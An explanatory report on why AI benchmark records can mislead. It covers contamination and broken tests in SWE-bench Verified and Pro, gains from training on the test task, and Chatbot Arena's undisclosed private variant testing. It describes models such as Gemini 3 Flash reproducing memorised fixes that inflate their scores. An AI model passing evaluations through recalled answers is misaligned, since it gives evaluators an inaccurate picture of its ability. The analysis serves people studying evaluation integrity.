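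The formula can also overstate the effect, because easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-copies, and a model would often have solved those anyway.

Developers can compare their training data with test items by meaning as well as by wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) does this for its 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K. Outsiders can seldom do the same. Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) that most developers publish neither their training data nor any figures on overlap with test sets.

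### SWE-bench Verified: remembered fixes and unfair tests

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault that people have already fixed. It must write its own fix, which counts as correct if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. Because the original fixes are public, Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination as high in a review for Epoch AI.

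OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the hidden tests were unfair, and models had seen some of the tasks in training.

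For the audit, engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not ask for.

If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The real limit is higher, because OpenAI called the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model may sometimes guess the right name. The limit still matters for recent records, because Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, put the leading models at 80–95% in September 2026.

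OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task did not explicitly specify. The model recalled that the setting had been added around that version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. This does not prove that recall caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

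Memorising the fix helps a model most on tasks with unfair tests. It adds only 0.2 to the expected number of tasks solved if the model would solve the task 80% of the time anyway, but it adds 1 if the task is otherwise impossible. Once the leading models solve nearly all the fair tasks, which model holds the record can depend on the unfair ones.

OpenAI looked for memorised items more directly by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the exact code change when given little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and might have hinted at them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

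The evidence shows that contamination occurred in models from all three companies, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so c is unknown. Its claim that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure during training therefore goes beyond the published evidence. To support that claim, OpenAI would have to show that newer models had memorized more tasks than older ones and that this accounted for their higher scores.

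Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, but OpenAI's engineers have already found errors in 82 tasks, or 16% of the total, and they left 362 tasks unexamined. Scores on Epoch's own version rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded the software and raised the limits under which models work. Epoch re-tested key models and left the older results out of its main chart, since the change would otherwise have looked like progress.

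Answers can also leak during the test. A project's files normally include a history of every later change, so a model could look up the human fix. Epoch deletes that part of the history and blocks internet access.

Even a fix that passes the tests without any leak may not be good enough for real use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. The three projects supply only 95 of the 500 tasks.

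### Newer and private coding tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. On Pro's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI searched Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Memorisation can hardly explain this rise. If true accuracy had stayed at 23.3%, models would have had to memorise 74% of the tasks to score 80.3%. Better models, more training on similar tasks and better software for running the models are more likely causes.

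OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation, which had stood for less than five months. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the date as 8 July. Some of the faults can raise scores rather than lower them, because some hidden tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

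The human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, 9.4% mainly because of weak tests and 24.7% for other reasons. If models could not pass that 24.7%, scores would stop at about 75%. The best score is higher, so models must be passing some tasks that the reviewers thought unfair. The models may have memorized the fix, or guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code.

Tests on private code are better protected against leaks. Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, also tests models on commercial code that is not public. According to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both lists in September 2026, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. This gap could come from a leak of the public tasks or from harder private tasks. Comparing several generations of models would help distinguish these explanations. Under the formula's assumptions, a growing leak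 would make the value of c calculated from the two scores rise with each generation.

### Training on the task

A model can also gain many points without having seen a single test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models on GSM8K and on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers had begun to mention adding question-and-answer material to their initial training data. They then fitted the equation

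accuracy = r + α max(0, log C − k) + θN

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the computation used in training, and k is the value of log C above which accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation.

The advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this training, the advantage, θ, was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

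They also reproduced the advantage by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained a lead similar to that of the newer models, and the lead disappeared once all the copies had received the same further training.

Another experiment suggests that memorised items were not the main cause. On ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually compare how probable a model finds each possible answer, without listing the options in the question. The newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but a large one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised content should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options, which supports this explanation.

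Fine-tuning all the models equally changed their GSM8K rankings by an average of 7.7 places, and one model moved by 21. This supports Hardt's view that language model rankings are less stable than ImageNet rankings.

### Does task training count as ability?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard task training as cheating. They compare it to training at high altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared for the thin air. Altitude training was never banned, and other athletes adopted it. A model that has practised school mathematics can solve more problems of that kind, including new ones, and its users benefit.

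On this view, giving models the same fine-tuning removes a real difference between them. If a newer model is better at mathematics because its developers chose better training data, giving an older model 600,000 mathematics problems helps it catch up. The experiment then shows where the newer model's skill came from, but not that the skill is fake.

This is a good argument for judging a model as released, but it does not make scores from different dates comparable. Suppose two models used the same amount of computation, one scored 40% on GSM8K in 2022 and the other 59% in 2024, and both would reach 70% after the same practice. The second is the better choice for immediate use, but its 19-point lead is not progress in general reasoning, because the first model could have gained those points at any time with a little extra training. Records compare scores across dates, so gains from such practice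 look like progress unless every model gets the same amount.

After equal fine-tuning, computation still had an effect, and larger models still scored higher. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured progress since November 2023 by how far newer models had raised the best accuracy available for a given amount of computation. Equal fine-tuning reduced that progress by a factor of six. The experiment is difficult to repeat for many current models because each one must be fine-tuned on a large amount of suitable material, which may not exist for every task.

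### How a leak differs from drift in sport

A growing leak can, for a while, produce the same surplus of records as steadily improving athletes. In the linear-drift model from athletics, improvement continues forever and the record rate settles at a constant. A leak can raise scores only until the whole test has been memorised. In the earlier example, this happens after 20 steps, when c reaches 100% and memorisation has added 40 points.

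Leaks also spread differently from advances in athletics. Athletes share training methods and shoes, but each new athlete still has to train. Once someone posts a test item and its answer online, any developer who collects the page may train on them, as may developers who reuse that data for later models. Successive models can therefore share a leak even if their developers never look at earlier scores.

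The difference is clearest when the test changes. A runner who has become faster, even through doping, is also faster on other courses, whereas a model that has only memorised answers loses its advantage when new items replace the old ones, as the weaker models did on GSM1k. Gains from training on near-copies or on the task may persist if the new items are in the same style, so detecting them requires a different kind of test.

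New test items stay uncontaminated only while they are secret. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it. They kept a few extra problems out of the test in case the others leaked before then.

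## Chatbot Arena: records chosen from undisclosed attempts

Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models, has no fixed test set that could leak, because visitors write new questions every day. Test-set reuse and contamination therefore matter much less there than on ImageNet or GSM8K. But the operators let developers test many versions of a model in private and publish a score for only one of them. Outsiders don't know how many attempts were made before a record, so they don't know what n to use in the 1/n rule.

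### From votes to a rating

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as an academic project, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

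A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. On the site's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The method can compare two models that were never paired by using the opponents they share.

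*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Chatbot Arena, calculates that a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against equally strong opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Some prompts repeat. The audit found that about 20% of prompts in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates, based on 197,217 conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The operators use a filter to limit how often a common prompt can count. They tightened it in July 2025, and it removes around 10% of votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

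### 27 variants before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to detect these tests while they were running. From January to March 2025, their program took part in 5,864 comparisons and asked the models to identify themselves. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the ratings.

They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and could not identify the developers of another 14. Meta tested its models shortly before releasing Llama 4. Another 16 Meta models appeared only on the separate leaderboard for images. What a model says about itself is imperfect evidence, and there was more of it for some models than for others. One of the 27 named Meta in 73 answers, and another did so in only one.

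According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one developer tested 27 variants before publishing a model that took second place. The audit had no access to the private scores, so it does not show how the developer, Meta, chose that model. The choice also involved more than luck, since the site's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preferences. They then added the downloadable version of Llama 4 to the site as a separate entry.

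Making more attempts can raise the odds of setting a record. The audit counted 243 public models on the leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. If each had been a single attempt and all attempts were equally good, a newcomer with one attempt would have had a 1 in 244 chance of setting a record. A newcomer that published the best of 27 attempts would have had a 27 in 270 chance, or 1 in 10.

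### What 20 attempts are worth

Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good variants and publishes the one with the best score. The best of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer gains about 1.87 standard errors over an equally good rival that tests one variant. This is about 12 points if each variant gets 3,000 votes, and about 21 points if each gets 1,000.

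Now suppose that m developers of equal merit compete for first place. One makes 20 independent draws and the others make one each, so there are 19 + m draws in all, and each is equally likely to be the best. The first developer leads with probability

20 / (19 + m)

With two developers this is 95%, and with ten it is 69%. If everyone had one attempt, the probabilities would be 50% and 10%.

Variants from one developer usually resemble each other because they start from the same base model. Suppose the results of any two variants have correlation ρ, while different developers' results are independent. The expected gain is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it falls from 1.87 to 1.32 standard deviations when ρ is 0.5. With ten developers, the chance of leading falls from 69% to about 44% when ρ is 0.5 and to just over 20% when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 1, the 20 variants amount to a single draw, and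 the chance is 10% again.

The variants are correlated in quality, but the random errors in their scores are nearly independent because each variant meets different voters and prompts. A developer who submits identical copies of a model therefore still gets several chances at a lucky score.

Hidden attempts don't necessarily produce extra records. If every published score is the best of 20 attempts, the published scores are still independent draws from one distribution, though a higher one, and the nth score still has a 1/n chance of being a record. A normal number of records is therefore not evidence that developers published all their attempts. Extra records are expected if the number of hidden attempts per release grows. For example, if the first release is the best of one attempt, the second the best of two, and so on, the expected number of records in ten releases is 4.0 instead of 2.9.

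### Lucky variants and better variants

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The copies' confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance just over a quarter of the time.

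They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so these voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

For larger numbers of variants, the paper relies on a simulation in which picking the best of 20 raises the expected score by about 50 points. (The summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the main text.) A gain of 50 points from 20 draws requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Random variation in 3,000 votes produces a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so nearly all of the simulated gain comes from assuming that some variants really are better than others.

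The table splits the expected gain from picking the best of 20 variants, with 3,000 votes each, into a real part and a part due to luck. All figures are in points.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Gain in score | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |

The more the variants differ, the larger the gain and the smaller the part due to luck. With unlimited votes, variants that differ still produce a gain, but all of it is real, because the developer has correctly found the variant that voters like best. Singh and colleagues call this remaining gain selection bias, but the winning score does not overstate the variant's true performance.

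It can still be unfair. In another of the paper's simulations, a developer whose models are worse on average overtakes a better developer by choosing among several variants, while the better developer submits only one. The leaderboard may then correctly show which published model voters prefer, but it misleads readers about which developer generally makes better models.

### Who gets the votes

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7%.

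The site also shows some models much more often than others. The highest daily share of comparisons for any one model was 34% at both Google and OpenAI, compared with 3.3% at the startup Reka. These maximums are records, so they tend to be higher for developers with many models. But with at least 100 comparisons sampled daily, chance cannot explain a tenfold difference.

To test how much training on such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

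| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters had produced these win rates, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points, far more than luck would add when picking the best of 20. But GPT-4o's preferences may differ from those of human voters. ArenaHard's rankings of models in general have agreed closely with Chatbot Arena's, but the agreement may be weaker for models trained on this kind of prompt. The MMLU scores did not improve, so the models did not get better at everything. Training on such prompts resembles training on the task more than contamination, because most future prompts will be new.

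### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the numbers and the charge of favouritism. It says that the rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they made more models. LMArena says it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also says the site showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, regardless of who had made them.

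The operators objected that the simulation's result depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The operators' own analysis put the effect of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each at about 11 points. For 50 identical variants, the normal model gives 14 points, while a formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix, σ√(2 ln N), gives 17.7. That formula is an upper limit, and here it exceeds the true average by about a quarter. The two sides therefore disagree by less than 7 points when the variants are identical, and most of the dispute is over variants that really differ.

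The operators have a good argument there. They say that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best one. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if private testing helps developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". The arithmetic in the table above supports them, but only for what voters on the site prefer. It doesn't address the complaint that some developers made many more attempts than others. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could run them.

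The operators also said the bias from luck quickly disappears as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether the site keeps the private votes. If it pools them with the new ones, a 12-point bias from 3,000 private votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. If it discards the private votes, the expected bias disappears at once.

Two of their other objections are partly right. They pointed out that ArenaHard has no human votes, so the training experiment does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. They also said open models received 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% they thought the paper implied. The paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement comes from the definition of "open".

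### The rules in 2026

A month after the audit appeared, LMArena (2025) announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the published score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025 it extended the policy to every model first tested anonymously, changing the label to "preliminary" and replacing the fixed threshold with "enough fresh votes".

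Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants. Arena sends them the results privately once a variant has at least 1,000 votes, and developers can withdraw a variant before then. If a developer wants a score listed before the official release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. This requirement addresses the confusion over Llama 4, but neither this policy nor a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires anyone to publish how many variants a developer tested or how those variants scored. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, along with a limit of perhaps three variants at a time.

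Arena has revised scores after a release. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. If Arena did this for every model after private testing, it would remove the part of the gain due to luck without requiring developers to disclose anything.

Arena now has a commercial interest in these rules. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. If the developers Arena ranks are among the customers, they may resist having to publish their failures.

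### Public races and private tests

Runners attempt records in public, under common rules, and the organisers publish the losers' times too. In London, the second and third men's times showed how much the conditions had helped. With Sawe's time alone, the race would have looked like one exceptional performance. Runners can also be selective, entering fast courses and waiting for good weather, but anyone can count the races they ran.

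Sawe's time of 1:59:30 stands even if luck helped him and he never runs as fast again. An Arena score, by contrast, estimates how often people will prefer a model's answers, so a score that is high by luck is an overestimate, and later votes will tend to lower it.

If developers disclosed all their attempts, some predictions of the independent-draws model would become usable again. If Nₖ variants lie behind the kth release and all the variants are exchangeable, Yang's formula for growing numbers of athletes gives the chance that the nth release is a record as Nₙ / (N₁ + … + Nₙ). The sum of these chances is the expected number of records, and a count far above it would be evidence of drift rather than of hidden attempts. This calculation needs the number of variants behind each release, not just a total for the whole site. Arena counted more than 400 public models and 300 private tests by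 May 2025. Even if all 300 were additional attempts, raising the total from 400 to 700 would add only 0.56 to the expected number of records, but one developer's chance of a record depends heavily on how many of the 300 were its own.

Publishing the private scores would settle much of the argument about the simulation. Suppose the scores of 20 variants had a standard deviation of 12 points and each had a standard error of 6.3. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 10 points, so the second row of the table would apply. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adjusts leaders' scores for selection and gives each model a range of plausible ranks. With the private scores, methods like this could also account for the unsuccessful variants.

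Disclosing the attempts would not make them exchangeable, because a developer can use the votes on its first ten variants to build the eleventh. Arena shares conversations with developers to help them do so. A list of attempts would not be enough to predict how many months a record will last, since that also depends on how fast developers make new attempts and how much their models improve.

The mix of prompts in the test also changes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat, which shifted the mix towards longer and harder prompts. Older models may never be tested on the new mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the operators had officially retired only 47. They also ran a simulation with four models, in which they changed the type of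 question halfway through and retired one model at that point. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed in, even though every vote was on record.
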